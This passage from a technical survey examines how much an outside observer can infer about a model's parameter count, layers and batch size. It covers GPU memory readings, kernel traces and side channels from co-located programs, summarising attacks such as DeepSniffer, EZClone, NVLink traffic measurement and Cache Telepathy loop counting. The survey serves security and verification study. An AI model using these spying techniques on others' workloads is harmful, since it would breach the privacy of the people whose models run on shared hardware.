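|---|---|---|
| Full copy on every GPU | 16P | 3.75 billion |
| Optimizer state sharded over 64 GPUs | 4P + 12P/64 | 14.3 billion |
| Optimizer state and gradients sharded over 64 GPUs | 2P + 14P/64 | 27.0 billion |
| Eight copies, each fully sharded over 8 GPUs | 16P/8 | 30 billion |
| One copy, fully sharded over 64 GPUs | 16P/64 | 240 billion |

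The arrangement therefore affects the estimate much more than the recipe does. At 12 bytes per parameter instead of 16, the two extremes would be 5 billion and 320 billion parameters, still a factor of 64 apart.

Some rows are more likely than others in practice. A customer may use 64 GPUs to train a 3.75-billion-parameter model quickly, but copying all 60 GB to every GPU wastes memory that sharding could free for larger batches. This makes sharding plausible but doesn't prove it. Traffic between the GPUs would be better evidence, because fully sharded GPUs have to send each other weights during every forward pass.

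The more serious problem is the assumption that all 60 GB is model state. An outside reading also includes activations and memory that is reserved but unused, and JAX reserves 60 GB by default on an 80 GB GPU. With 16 bytes per parameter and everything in GPU memory, 240 billion is still an upper limit on the model's size, since activations can only reduce the space for parameters. But 3.75 billion is not a lower limit, because the model could be much smaller if most of the 60 GB were activations or unused memory.

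### Changes in memory over time

Memory use also follows a pattern when a training job starts. Shi and Elkhatib found that simulating one iteration was enough to predict the peak memory of a job with plain gradient descent. With optimizers such as Adam, they had to simulate two, because Adam creates its momentum and variance during the first optimizer step and keeps them from then on. The second iteration therefore needs room for both the activations and this optimizer state.

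If batches have the same size and the program frees memory in the usual order, the second iteration should raise the peak by roughly the size of the optimizer state, and an outside reading could show that rise. With 32-bit Adam, momentum and variance take 8 bytes per parameter, so a 10 GB rise would suggest about 1.25 billion parameters on that GPU. This estimate is rough because optimizer state can occupy memory that PyTorch has kept from the first iteration, and fragmentation also affects the total. Some mixed-precision programs create their 32-bit copies of the weights before the first iteration, so the rise would not include those copies.

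After that, the reading often stays flat while memory use inside the job keeps changing. Activations accumulate during each forward pass and are freed during the backward pass, which produces one peak per batch. The customer can see these peaks with PyTorch's own functions, but an outside tool shows them only if the program returns freed memory to the driver. JAX has a setting that does this, but its documentation recommends it mainly for debugging or saving memory because it is very slow. A flat reading therefore doesn't indicate that a job is inference, though repeated peaks in step with the job's activity would suggest training.

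Memory use can look equally flat in a serving job. *vAttention* (Prabhu, Nayak et al., 2024) describes the popular PagedAttention method as allocating cache memory on demand. vLLM does this inside memory it has already reserved, so an outside reading stays the same whether the cache is full or empty. In a simpler PyTorch program that reserves nothing in advance, memory use would grow as texts got longer.

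Such growth would give a clue to the architecture independent of the size of the weights. An observer who knew how many tokens the job had processed could divide the growth by that number to get the KV cache per token, which limits the possible combinations of layers and key-value heads. But the observer would need another source for the token count, and because PyTorch keeps freed memory, any growth that fits in space left over from earlier requests would be hidden.

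A change in the number of GPUs could help show whether the model state is sharded. If the customer in the previous example restarted the job on 128 GPUs instead of 64, fully sharded state would fall from 60 GB to 30 GB per GPU, while a complete copy on each GPU would still take 60 GB. The comparison works only if the memory reading changes with the size of the model state, so it would fail for software that reserves a fixed share of memory.

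### Inferring the batch size

An observer who knows the model can try to infer the batch size by subtraction. Suppose a customer trains Llama 3.1 8B with the weights, gradients and optimizer state sharded over eight GPUs. These take 16.1 GB per GPU, and each GPU has 52.6 GB in use. The remaining 36.5 GB is mostly activations, which by the 34sbh formula would correspond to four sequences of 2,048 tokens on each GPU.

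The same 36.5 GB would also fit one text of 8,192 tokens. With fused attention, activation memory depends on the product of text length and batch size, so you can't work out either one from memory alone. Recomputation adds another uncertainty, because a program that stores only each layer's input and recomputes the rest one layer at a time could fit about 44 texts of 2,048 tokens in that space.

The batch size may also have changed since the program reserved its memory. According to PyTorch, a program that has run a batch of N inputs can process N − 1 in the memory it already has, but needs new memory for N + 1. A larger batch may therefore raise the reading, but a smaller one normally won't lower it. The reading can also rise by more than the larger batch needs, because the new tensors only partly fill the old pieces of memory and leave unusable gaps. PyTorch has an experimental option that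 reduces this waste by extending existing pieces instead of requesting separate ones.

When a serving engine reserves its cache in advance, a memory reading shows how much the engine can hold rather than how much it is using. If Llama 3.1 8B runs at 16 bits in a 72 GB reservation, about 56 GB remains for the cache and working space. That is enough for at most 427,000 tokens, or 52 texts of 8,192 tokens each, but the engine may be processing only one text or none. vLLM can fit more than 52 if the texts share a long beginning, because by default it reuses the cache entries for that beginning.

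### The accuracy of the reverse calculation

Shi and Elkhatib wanted to prevent out-of-memory failures, which they say end about 9% of training jobs at Microsoft and Meta. They did not test on real jobs whether memory use can be turned back into a parameter count, and xMem and GPUMemNet were not tested this way either. The error rates of these tools therefore don't measure how often an operator could identify an unknown model.

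Errors of the same size would matter more when inferring a parameter count from memory use. Shi and Elkhatib found a median error of 5.46% for image networks. For Llama 3.2 1B with a batch of 16 texts, that percentage would amount to 3.1 GB of the 56 GB total. If an observer attributed those 3.1 GB to model state at 16 bytes per parameter, the estimate would be off by 0.19 billion parameters, about 16% of the model, even if the observer already knew the batch size, text length, training recipe and sharding.

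## What does a record of GPU kernels reveal about a model's layers?

The operator in the serving example could not tell from a memory reading alone whether 16 GB of weights meant 8, 16 or 32 billion parameters. A kernel trace can resolve this because it lists the calculations a model performs, and their sizes depend on the dimensions of the layers, whatever the precision of the weights. How much an observer can recover depends on which details the trace includes.

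### What a kernel trace contains

*EZClone* (O'Brien Weiss, Alves and Kundu, 2023) describes two kinds of record that nvprof, an older NVIDIA profiler, can make. Time-series mode lists every kernel and memory copy in order, with durations. Aggregate mode gives only summary figures for each kernel over the whole run, such as the number of calls and their average, shortest and longest durations. Other profilers also record the launch dimensions (how many blocks of threads each kernel used) and counts of memory traffic.

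| Field | What it can disclose | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Type of operation, often its precision and tile size | The same layer may use different kernels at different batch sizes |
| Launch dimensions | Size of the result, rounded up to whole tiles | Some kernels always launch the same number of blocks |
| Duration | Amount of computation or memory traffic | It also depends on the GPU and the batch |
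| Bytes read and written | Sizes of weights, inputs and results | Caches absorb part of the traffic |
| Order | Depth and sequence of layer types | One kernel may do the work of several layers |

Kernel names are the easiest part of the record to use. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues print part of a profile of GoogLeNet, an image classifier. The two kernels that took the most time, together 63% of the total, have "convolve" and "winograd" in their names. Both compute convolutional layers, which slide small filters across an image. Winograd is a method of computing convolutions with fewer multiplications.

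Launch dimensions are more useful for measuring a layer. A matrix multiplication kernel usually divides its result into tiles and assigns each tile to one block. Suppose the tiles are 128 × 128 and Llama 3.1 8B computes vocabulary scores for at most 128 tokens. A vocabulary of 128,256 then needs 1,002 blocks, while one of 128,000 needs 1,000, so the block count would show which of the two published sizes the program uses. The count alone would not give the exact size, because any width from 128,129 to 128,256 needs 1,002 blocks.

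Traces from PyTorch's own profiler leave almost nothing to infer, because the profiler runs inside the customer's program and records each layer's settings along with its kernels. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues wrote a parser that turned these records back into PyTorch code, and it reconstructed all the PyTorch image networks. To get such a record from someone else's program, they propose replacing its PyTorch library with a copy that has the profiler switched on. An operator who did that would be tampering with the customer's software rather than just observing it.

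### Reading dimensions from matrix multiplications

Most of a transformer's computation is multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix. The first matrix has one row per token, so M is the number of tokens in the batch. The second holds the weights. K is the length of each token's vector before the multiplication, and N is its length afterwards. The result has M × N entries, each of which takes K multiplications and about K additions, so the whole multiplication takes about 2MNK operations.

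For Llama 3.1 8B and a prompt of 2,048 tokens, one layer performs these multiplications:

| Multiplication | M | K | N | Weights | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 2,048 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 16.8 million | 68.7 billion |
| Keys | 2,048 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 4.2 million | 17.2 billion |
| Values | 2,048 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 4.2 million | 17.2 billion |
| Attention output | 2,048 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 16.8 million | 68.7 billion |
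| Feed-forward expansion | 2,048 | 4,096 | 14,336 | 58.7 million | 240.5 billion |
| Second expansion | 2,048 | 4,096 | 14,336 | 58.7 million | 240.5 billion |
| Feed-forward contraction | 2,048 | 14,336 | 4,096 | 58.7 million | 240.5 billion |
| Whole layer | | | | 218.1 million | 893.4 billion |

The hidden dimension, 4,096, appears as K in every multiplication that starts a block and as N in every multiplication that ends one. The feed-forward width, 14,336, appears as N in both expansions and as K in the contraction. Because each dimension appears in several kernels, an observer can check its value in one kernel against another.

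Serving engines often merge the query, key and value matrices into one, and the two expansions into another. The trace then contains multiplications with N = 6,144 and N = 28,672. An observer can still work out the separate sizes from the other multiplications. The contraction has K = 14,336, so 28,672 must be two expansions side by side. The attention output has K = 4,096, so the queries account for 4,096 of the 6,144, and the keys and values for 1,024 each. The observer can't tell from the shapes whether 1,024 means 8 heads of length 128 or 16 heads of length 64, although the name of the attention kernel may include the head size.

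Few traces list M, N and K directly, but a profiler that counts operations and memory traffic provides enough to calculate them. At 16 bits, the kernel writes 2MN bytes, so dividing the operations by the bytes written gives K. It reads 2K(M + N) bytes, so dividing the bytes read by 2K gives M + N. In the feed-forward expansion above:

- K = 240.5 billion operations / 58.7 million bytes written = 4,096
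- M + N = 134.2 million bytes read / 8,192 = 16,384
- M × N = 58.7 million bytes written / 2 = 29.4 million

The two numbers with this sum and product are 2,048 and 14,336. The calculation doesn't show which one is the batch size, but observing a second batch of a different size would, because M changes and N doesn't. Real counts are less exact because a kernel may read the same data twice or leave part of its result in the cache. But designers usually choose dimensions that are multiples of 64 or 128, so an observer who calculates 4,070 can guess 4,096.

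### Batch size

M also gives the batch size, which usually can't be inferred from a serving engine's memory footprint. When a language model generates text, each forward pass normally handles one new token per text, so M = 16 means the engine is working on 16 texts. When the model processes prompts, M is the total number of tokens, so M = 2,048 could mean one prompt of that length or four prompts of 512. Many engines mix new prompts and ongoing texts in a single pass, and M is then the total number of tokens from both.

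The attention kernels can help separate these cases, because they compare tokens only within the same text. The number of attention operations grows with the square of the text length. One text of 8,192 tokens therefore takes about four times as many as four texts of 2,048, although M is 8,192 in both cases and the activations take the same memory.

In training, every matrix multiplication in the forward pass has two counterparts in the backward pass, one that computes the gradient of the layer's input and one that computes the gradient of its weights. Each uses the same three dimensions in different positions and takes another 2MNK operations. These extra kernels distinguish training from inference much more clearly than a flat memory reading does.

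### Counting layers and adding up the parameters

Llama 3.1 8B runs the same group of kernels 32 times between the embedding lookup and the final projection, once per layer, so an observer can find the model's depth by counting the groups. During generation, the groups continue without a break from one token to the next, so the observer needs a marker for the end of each pass. The final projection can serve as that marker because its output dimension, N = 128,256, is far larger than any other N in the trace.

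The 32 layers contain 6.98 billion parameters, and the final projection brings the total to 7.50 billion. The rest of the model's 8.03 billion parameters are in the embedding table. The program copies one row per token from this table rather than multiplying by it, and the copying kernel looks much the same whether the table has 1,000 rows or 128,256. An observer can infer that the table has one row for each token in the vocabulary, but not whether the final projection uses the same matrix. A memory reading taken just after loading could show whether the matrix is shared, since 16-bit weights would take 15.0 GB with one shared matrix and 16.1 GB with two separate ones.

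Sharding breaks some of these steps. With tensor parallelism over eight GPUs, each GPU computes an eighth of the feed-forward expansion, so its trace shows a width of 1,792 instead of 14,336, but the hidden dimension is still visible as K = 4,096. With pipeline parallelism, one GPU's trace contains only some of the layers, but those layers are complete. In a mixture-of-experts model, the feed-forward kernels show the dimensions of one expert. The observer can look for the number of experts in the small multiplication that chooses among them, because it has one output per expert.

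### What durations alone can show

Suppose the trace contains only the order and duration of the kernels. If an H100 performed 600 trillion operations per second on large matrices, the feed-forward expansion above would take 0.40 milliseconds. That duration gives the product of M, N and K but not their individual values, so a layer half as wide processing twice as many tokens would take equally long. Likewise, a model with 8 billion parameters takes about as long to process 2,048 tokens as a model with 16 billion takes to process 1,024.

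Some of the architecture is still recoverable. The pattern of durations repeats 32 times, which shows that the model has 32 layers. The durations also give the relative sizes of two matrix multiplications, as long as the GPU runs equally fast on both. For example, an expansion takes 3.5 times as long as the query multiplication, which matches the ratio of 14,336 to 4,096. Finding the absolute dimensions, the parameter count and the batch size requires another source of information.

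Text generation with small batches is an exception. The GPU then spends most of each kernel's time reading weights from memory, so the number of texts in the batch has little effect on how long the kernel takes. An H100 can read 3.35 TB per second, so reading the 117 MB of weights in one feed-forward expansion takes at least 35 microseconds, and a full pass through the model takes at least 4.5 milliseconds. An observer who knows the GPU can convert these times into bytes of weights, but also needs to know the precision to calculate the number of parameters.

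In *NeurObfuscator*, Li, He and colleagues (2021) measured how much the missing fields matter for image networks. They generated 6,000 random networks for small images and 6,000 for larger ones, ran them on two NVIDIA graphics cards, and recorded every kernel with a profiler. They then used three selections of fields to train one set of models to predict the sequence of layers and another to predict the dimensions of convolution layers.

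| Fields used | Sequence error, small images | Sequence error, larger images | Dimension error, small images | Dimension error, larger images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration only | 0.08–0.13 | 0.18–0.30 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Duration and main-memory traffic | 0.02–0.10 | 0.03–0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Duration, memory traffic and cache counters | 0–0.01 | 0–0.004 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The sequence error is the number of layers an observer would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the prediction, divided by the true number of layers. The dimension error adds the relative errors for the numbers of input and output channels, which play the role of K and N in a convolution. Memory traffic made the largest difference to the dimension predictions, as the arithmetic above suggests. Li and colleagues deliberately assumed an attacker with exact measurements and tested on networks from the same random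 generator as the training data. An observer of a real job would have noisier data and would not know the batch size.

### DeepSniffer

The best-known attempt to recover a full sequence of layers from such data is *DeepSniffer*, by Hu, Liang and colleagues (2020). They imagined an attacker who has bought a device containing a hidden image classifier and who can tap the connections on its circuit board. The attacker sees when the CPU launches kernels, when they finish, and which memory addresses they read and write, but the data at those addresses may be encrypted.

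Hu and colleagues ran the networks with PyTorch on an NVIDIA K40 and read the GPU's performance counters to imitate the data they would get from tapping wires. The experiment therefore tests what someone can infer from a good kernel record, but not how hard it is to get that record.

*Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (2019), an earlier version of the work by the same group, explains why an observer can't read the layers directly from the kernels. NVIDIA's library had seven ways to compute a convolution and picked one at runtime. A single convolution could turn into more than ten kernels, and a typical network ran between 65 and 1,500. Without names, an observer doesn't know where one layer stops and the next begins.

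DeepSniffer uses five measurements for each kernel:

- its duration
- the bytes it reads
- the bytes it writes
- the ratio of its input to its output, where the input is taken to be whatever the previous kernel wrote
- the distance back to the kernels whose results it uses, which requires memory addresses

Different types of layer often leave records too similar to tell apart. When Hu and colleagues classified each kernel separately, they got about 30% wrong, and more than half in deeper networks. They improved on this by treating the trace like speech, where a listener can often work out a misheard word from the rest of the sentence. Neighboring layers give similar clues, because a convolution is usually followed by normalization or by a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, and rarely by a fully connected layer, which is an ordinary matrix multiplication.

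Hu and colleagues used a standard model design from speech recognition. An LSTM, a network that carries information along a sequence, processes the measurements kernel by kernel and estimates the probability of each of seven layer types. A decoder then searches for the most probable sequence of layers, and it can merge several kernels into one layer. Training maximizes the total probability of the correct sequence over all the ways of dividing the kernels among its layers, so nobody has to mark the boundaries by hand. The researchers generated 8,500 random networks, used 80% for training and kept the rest to check for overfitting.

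They tested it on well-known image networks, using the same measure of sequence error as in the table above:

| Network | Memory addresses used | Sequence error |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | No | 0.020 |
| VGG19 | No | 0.017 |
| ResNet34 | Yes | 0.040 |
| ResNet101 | Yes | 0.067 |
| ResNet152 | Yes | 0.068 |
| NASNet-large | Yes | 0.144 |

AlexNet and VGG19 are simple chains of layers. The other networks have branches or shortcuts, and NASNet, which a search program designed, is the most irregular. Even for NASNet, the method got about six in seven layers right. It also tolerated imprecise measurements fairly well. When Hu and colleagues increased the random noise from 5% to 30%, the average error rose from 0.08 to 0.16.

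Memory addresses also show how the layers connect. Weights and input images don't change during inference, so if a kernel reads an address that an earlier kernel wrote, it must be reading the output of the earlier kernel's layer. DeepSniffer connects the two layers wherever this happens. A few shared addresses are enough, so the record doesn't have to be complete.

A kernel record is least reliable for recovering a layer's dimensions. ReLU kernels read nearly all their input from main memory, so the number of bytes they read gives the size of the previous layer's output with up to 98% accuracy. But that size is the product of height, width and number of channels, and many combinations give the same product. Hu and colleagues assumed square images and common filter settings, then chose at random among the remaining combinations, and did not claim to recover the true dimensions.

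Their final experiment asked whether such an imperfect copy is useful. An adversarial example is an image with small changes that make a classifier give a wrong answer. An attacker who can't see inside the target can develop the changes on substitute networks and hope that they also work on the target. Hu and colleagues attacked ResNet18 with 1,000 images, each of which was supposed to produce a particular wrong answer, and compared groups of substitutes:

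| Substitute networks | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Mixed families | 14.6% |
| VGG family | 18.1% |
| DenseNet family | 25.5% |
| Other ResNets | 43% |
| Four versions of the extracted architecture | 75.9% |

Extraction raised the success rate of adversarial attacks from 14.6–25.5% to 75.9%, but the fourth row shows that an attacker who knew only that the target was some kind of ResNet would already have reached 43%. The experiment covers a single target. It shows that an architecture with the wrong dimensions can be good enough for adversarial attacks, but that doesn't make it good enough for estimating a model's size.

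### EZClone

An attacker who recognized the target as ResNet18 could have trained a ResNet18 and skipped the reconstruction. EZClone takes this approach. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues profiled each candidate network, trained a classifier on the profiles, and used it to identify the network in a program whose code they treated as hidden. They used nvprof's aggregate mode, so the profiles didn't include the order of the kernels.

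The candidates were 36 image networks from PyTorch's library, in nine families. Each profile covered ten inferences, run one at a time on an otherwise idle Quadro RTX 8000, and contained up to 473 numbers. A random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees), trained on 38 profiles per network and tested on another 12, identified all 36 networks correctly.

The classifier needed only three numbers from the profile to reach 100% accuracy: the total time in one comparison kernel, the average time of a batch normalization kernel, and the total time in one convolution kernel. Given only which kernels and calls occurred, without any times, it identified the network in about half the cases. Clock speeds, temperature and power alone gave 60% accuracy, compared with under 3% for guessing. The random forest had classified its training profiles perfectly from those same readings, so it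 had partly memorized details specific to those runs.

O'Brien Weiss and colleagues then changed the conditions, using the 25 most informative kernel measurements. The table gives the results for the random forest and for naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier:

| Difference between training and test profiles | Random forest | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| Networks trained on other images, with 10 classes instead of 1,000 | 100% | 100% |
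| The same, with half of each network pruned | 100% | 100% |
| Profiles from an RTX 8000, test on a Tesla T4 | 41.7% | 72.2% |
| Profiles from a Tesla T4, test on an RTX 8000 | 44.4% | 75.0% |

Pruning, which sets the least important weights to zero, made no difference to these two classifiers because PyTorch still performs the multiplications by zero. Changing the GPU made a large difference, although naive Bayes still identified the right family 97% of the time. An observer who owns the same GPU model can avoid this problem. Preparation is quick because most of the classifiers needed only one profile per candidate, which takes about 45 seconds.

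The list of candidates is a stricter limit, because EZClone always outputs a network from that list. It would label a customer's own design as the candidate it most resembled. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues also ran the hidden program themselves, with inputs they chose and one image at a time. In a live job the customer chooses the batch size, and the three most useful numbers are all times, which a larger batch would change.

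### Fused kernels, tuning and CUDA graphs

DeepSniffer's experiments used software in which normalization and ReLU usually ran as separate kernels. Neural network compilers such as TVM, which is open source, instead combine, or fuse, several operations into a single kernel without storing the intermediate results (*TVM*, 2018). *Fusing Depthwise and Pointwise Convolutions for Efficient Inference on GPUs* (2024) notes that TVM and NVIDIA's library both fuse a convolution with the normalization and activation that follow.

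Three layers then leave one entry in the trace. DeepSniffer also loses its source of dimensions, because it gets them from the memory traffic of separate ReLU kernels, and there is no such traffic when the ReLU runs inside the convolution kernel.

Compilers also tune their kernels. After fusing operations, TVM can try many ways of dividing up the work and keep the fastest, as *Relay* (2019) describes. Two layers of the same shape may therefore have different durations and launch sizes on different GPUs, or before and after tuning. However, when Li and colleagues tuned one convolution three times, with up to 200, 400 and 800 trials, they got the same result each time. An observer with the same compiler and GPU could therefore reproduce the customer's kernels and learn what they look like.

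That may explain why papers seem to disagree about whether attacks work on compiled networks. In *Layer Sequence Extraction of Optimized DNNs Using Side-Channel Information Leaks*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) write that earlier attacks fail on networks with fused operations. In *NeurObfuscator*, the predictors made almost no errors on networks compiled with TVM when they had cache counters. But Li and colleagues had trained them on TVM's own traces, and the predictors had to identify only the main operation in each kernel, ignoring any normalization or ReLU fused into it.

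Sun and colleagues use two models. The first learns TVM's fusion patterns, within and between layers, and predicts which operations each part of the trace contains. The second uses the order of those operations to predict the sequence of layers. They report better results than earlier methods, and were the first to recover recurrent networks as well as convolutional ones. The trace still contains the information that the older methods relied on, even though fusion had made those methods out of date.

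Compiler settings can still make traces less informative to an observer. *CVS* (2026), an unfinished project on small devices, chose options in TVM and NVIDIA's TensorRT for this purpose. This raised the error rate of attacks by 24% over the default settings and slowed inference by less than 5%.

CUDA graphs also affect the trace. A program normally submits kernels one by one, but with a CUDA graph it records a sequence of launches once and then starts the whole sequence with a single call, which saves time when the kernels are short. The GPU still runs the same kernels, so a profiler that records each of them loses nothing. A log kept on the CPU would contain one launch instead of hundreds, and DeepSniffer's hypothetical attacker, who times kernels by watching messages between the CPU and the GPU, would have the same problem. Serving engines often record graphs for only a few batch sizes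 and pad smaller batches with dummy entries, so M = 16 may mean anything from 9 to 16 texts.

Fusion hides less about transformers than about image networks. Compilers readily merge normalization and activation functions into neighboring kernels, but the large matrix multiplications, which use nearly all the parameters, usually keep their own kernels. The matrix-shape method therefore still applies to a compiled Llama if the trace includes launch dimensions or memory traffic. DeepSniffer and EZClone did not test this because they used only image classifiers. Later work studied transformers, including *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025), which infers layers and attention heads from a GPU's power and temperature without a kernel trace.

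## What have programs sharing a machine learned about another user's model?

In the kernel-trace experiments, the researchers could attach a profiler to the program they were studying. Another user on the same machine can't, so they have to run their own program and measure how the other user's program affects it. Security researchers call the measuring program the spy and the program it observes the target.

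Several groups have used programs to spy on a neural network running on the same machine. On GPUs, these programs mostly either recovered a single dimension of the network or identified the model from a list. The experiments that recovered most of a network's structure ran on CPUs.

### GPU memory queries and performance counters

Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues (2019), in *Side Channel Attacks on GPUs*, extended their own paper of the previous year on what an ordinary user's program can learn about its neighbor. They considered three signals:

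- Free memory. A function in NVIDIA's software reports how much GPU memory is available. A spy that calls it repeatedly sees when another program takes or releases memory, and how much.
- Performance counters. A program may read these only for its own kernels, but its neighbor affects them. When the target uses the cache, it displaces the spy's data, and the spy counts more cache misses.
- Timing. The spy's own operations take longer when the target competes for the same hardware.

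The three attacks in the paper use free memory and performance counters, and most of the results have nothing to do with neural networks:

| Signal | What the spy inferred | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Free memory | Which of 200 popular websites a browser was loading | 90.4% precision |
| Free memory | The time between keystrokes in a password box | Average error below 0.1%, standard deviation 3.1% |
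| Performance counters | Which of 200 popular websites a browser was loading | 93.0% precision |
| Performance counters | The number of neurons in a network's input layer | 88.6% precision |

Precision is the share of the spy's answers that are correct, averaged here over the possible answers. The first result depends on a browser setting that makes the GPU draw whole pages, and with the default settings of the time, precision was 59%.

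The neural network attack targeted a training program from Rodinia, a collection of GPU benchmarks. Naghibijouybari and colleagues varied the network's input layer between 64 and 65,536 neurons and ran each size ten times. During each run, the spy launched kernels designed to put load on the caches and computing units, and recorded its counters after each kernel. The researchers summarized about 100 readings per run with statistics such as the average and the slope, and trained classifiers on those statistics. The best classifier compared each new run with the most similar earlier runs. Counters for memory writes and cache traffic were among the most informative.

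The size of the input layer is the number of values in each input. It gives one dimension of the first weight matrix, but not the network's depth or the width of any later layer. The classifier could choose only among sizes it had seen in training. Naghibijouybari and colleagues call the attack a proof of concept. They checked that the signals exist on three GPUs, including the Tesla K40, a data center card, but report accuracy only for the GeForce GTX 745, a desktop graphics card. The spy and the target ran at the same time through Multi-Process Service, which Wang and Oswald consider unsuitable for customers who don't trust one another.

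No experiment in the paper used free memory to infer the size of a neural network. The success with websites is weak evidence that this would work, because a browser makes dozens of allocations as it loads a page, and their sizes form a recognizable pattern. A serving engine may make a single large reservation instead. Even if a co-tenant recorded the drop in free memory as the weights loaded, that reading would leave the model's size as uncertain as it would for an operator.

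### Time slices

Without Multi-Process Service, programs that share a GPU take turns. Naghibijouybari and colleagues also tested a spy in this setting, which launched many very short kernels between the target's kernels. Each context switch slowed the spy's next kernel, especially its use of caches and memory, and the counters changed with the target model's parameters. They report no accuracy for this version. *Leaky DNN* (2020) later used the same kind of switch to attack neural networks.

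*TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) uses the GPU's switching between programs to spy on a target, without using performance counters or competing for a cache. The spy runs an empty loop on a single GPU thread. NVIDIA's scheduler lets each program run for at most a fixed time before switching to the next, so a loop slightly longer than this limit doesn't finish in one turn. The GPU pauses it, runs the target and then resumes the loop, while the spy's clock keeps counting.

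Suppose the loop takes 3 milliseconds on an idle GPU and 4.4 milliseconds when it shares the GPU with the target. The target's turn then lasted about 1.4 milliseconds. The turn is shorter when the target has little work, so a long series of these measurements shows how the target's GPU use rises and falls. This record is much coarser than a kernel trace because one turn can contain many kernels.

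Kim and colleagues recorded these patterns while PyTorch trained 20 different models on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. A classifier then had to name the model. They report F1 scores, which combine precision with recall (the share of each model's runs that the classifier recognized):

| Conditions | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Only the spy and the target | 94.4% |
| Fixed number of other programs | 85.9% |
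| Strongly varying number of other programs, worst case | 50.2% |

Random guessing among 20 models would be right about 5% of the time, so even the worst case reveals something. Changing the training images made little difference, with scores of 94.8% on one set and 94.0% on another. Multi-Process Service didn't prevent the measurements. In a separate test, the spy identified 92.1% of websites without it and 93.6% with it.

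The spy recovers the architecture's name but not its layer dimensions. As with EZClone, this is enough to identify a published architecture but not to reconstruct a customer's own design. Kim and colleagues present the work as evidence of a new source of leakage rather than as a more powerful attack.

### Caches and links between GPUs

A spy program can run on a different GPU from its target. In *Spy in the GPU-box*, Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues (2022) experimented on a DGX-1, an NVIDIA server with eight P100 GPUs. Fast connections called NVLink let a program on one GPU use the memory of another. Dutta and colleagues found that data accessed this way stay in the second-level cache of the GPU that owns the memory. A spy on GPU B can therefore reserve memory on GPU A and compete with a target there for A's cache.

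The spy uses a method called Prime+Probe. It fills part of the cache with its own data, waits, and then reads the data again, timing each read. A read is fast if the data are still in the cache and slow if another program has displaced them. Between GPUs, the difference was easy to measure because a fast read took roughly 630 clock cycles and a slow one roughly 950. The spy needed only an ordinary user account, although the researchers first had to work out the layout of the cache by experiment.

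For their neural network test, Dutta and colleagues trained a small PyTorch network to recognize handwritten digits. It had one hidden layer, meaning a layer between the input and the output, with 64, 128, 256 or 512 neurons. The spy watched half of the cache's 2,048 sections:

| Neurons in the hidden layer | Average cache misses |
|---|---|
| 64 | 5,653 |
| 128 | 6,846 |
| 256 | 8,744 |
| 512 | 10,197 |

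The number of misses rises each time the network's width doubles, but by much less than the network's size. If the network is an ordinary one with 784 inputs and ten outputs, it grows about eightfold from the smallest version to the largest, from about 51,000 parameters to 407,000, while misses increase 1.8 times. An observer would therefore need runs of known networks on the same kind of GPU to convert a miss count into a width.

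Even the largest version takes only 1.6 MB with 32-bit weights, so it would fit in the P100's 4 MB cache. Any network too large for the cache might displace the spy's data every time, and the count would then stop rising with network size. Dutta and colleagues call this test preliminary and give no accuracy for it. Their 99.91% accuracy is for identifying which of six standard GPU programs was running, and none of those was a neural network. They also ran their experiments on a quiet machine.

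The connections between GPUs also leak information. *NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) measured traffic on NVLink in two ways. A spy program can time a fixed-size transfer over a shared link, which takes longer when the target is using the link. On some driver versions, it can also read counters of total traffic, which include other programs' data.

On the DGX-1 and on a Google Cloud machine with eight V100 GPUs, they got these results:

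- Within one machine, the spy identified which of 18 scientific and deep-learning applications was running, with an F1 score of up to 97.8%.
- Within one machine, it identified which of 50 cartoon characters a rendering program was drawing, with a score of up to 91.6%.
- Between two virtual machines on Google Cloud, it identified the characters with a score above 88%.

The last result surprised the researchers because the two virtual machines had separate GPUs and did not communicate. An NVLink still connected the GPUs, although neither customer was using it. The spy could not slow down the target's transfers in this arrangement, so it needed the counters, which it accessed by installing an older driver on its own virtual machine.

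None of these attacks recovered a model's architecture. The deep-learning applications were identified from a fixed list, as were Kim and colleagues' 20 models. Link traffic could in principle reveal more when a customer splits a model over several GPUs, though Zhang and colleagues did not test this. With tensor parallelism, the GPUs exchange results whose size depends on the hidden dimension and the number of tokens, so the volume of traffic would give the product of the two.

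### Loop counts in matrix multiplications

The most complete recovery of layer dimensions by a program sharing the machine used CPU caches. *Cache Telepathy* (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, 2018) studied what a spy program on the same processor chip could learn, at a time when many companies ran trained models on CPUs. What the spy program can learn depends on how software multiplies large matrices.

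As on a GPU, most of the work is multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix. For a convolutional layer, the library rearranges the image so that the convolution becomes a matrix multiplication. M is then the number of positions in the output image, K is the number of input channels times the area of a filter, and N is the number of filters.

These matrices are usually too large for the cache, so the library cuts them into blocks and works through the blocks in three nested loops. If the blocks have dimensions P, Q and R, the loops run this many times, rounded up:

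- M / P
- K / Q
- N / R

The block sizes are constants in the source code of OpenBLAS, an open-source library. Counting the loops therefore gives a spy program each dimension to within one block. This is much like inferring a matrix's width from the number of blocks in a GPU kernel launch.

Timing narrows the range further. OpenBLAS doesn't leave a small remainder for the last round of a loop. It divides what is left equally between the last two rounds, and a smaller block takes proportionally less time. For M, the formula is:

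M = (number of rounds − 2) × P + 2 × P × (time of last round / time of normal round)

Suppose the block size P is 512 and the spy counts four rounds. M could then be anything from 1,537 to 2,048. If the last round takes 60% as long as a normal one, the formula gives 2 × 512 + 2 × 512 × 0.6, or about 1,638.

The spy can count the rounds with Prime+Probe or Flush+Reload. Flush+Reload works only if the two programs share one copy of the library in memory, as programs on the same system often do. The spy removes a piece of the library's code from the cache, waits, and then times reading it back. A fast read means the target ran that code during the wait. Yan and colleagues found that both methods worked about equally well for measuring the matrices, and they used Flush+Reload for the rest of their tests.

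#### From matrices to layers

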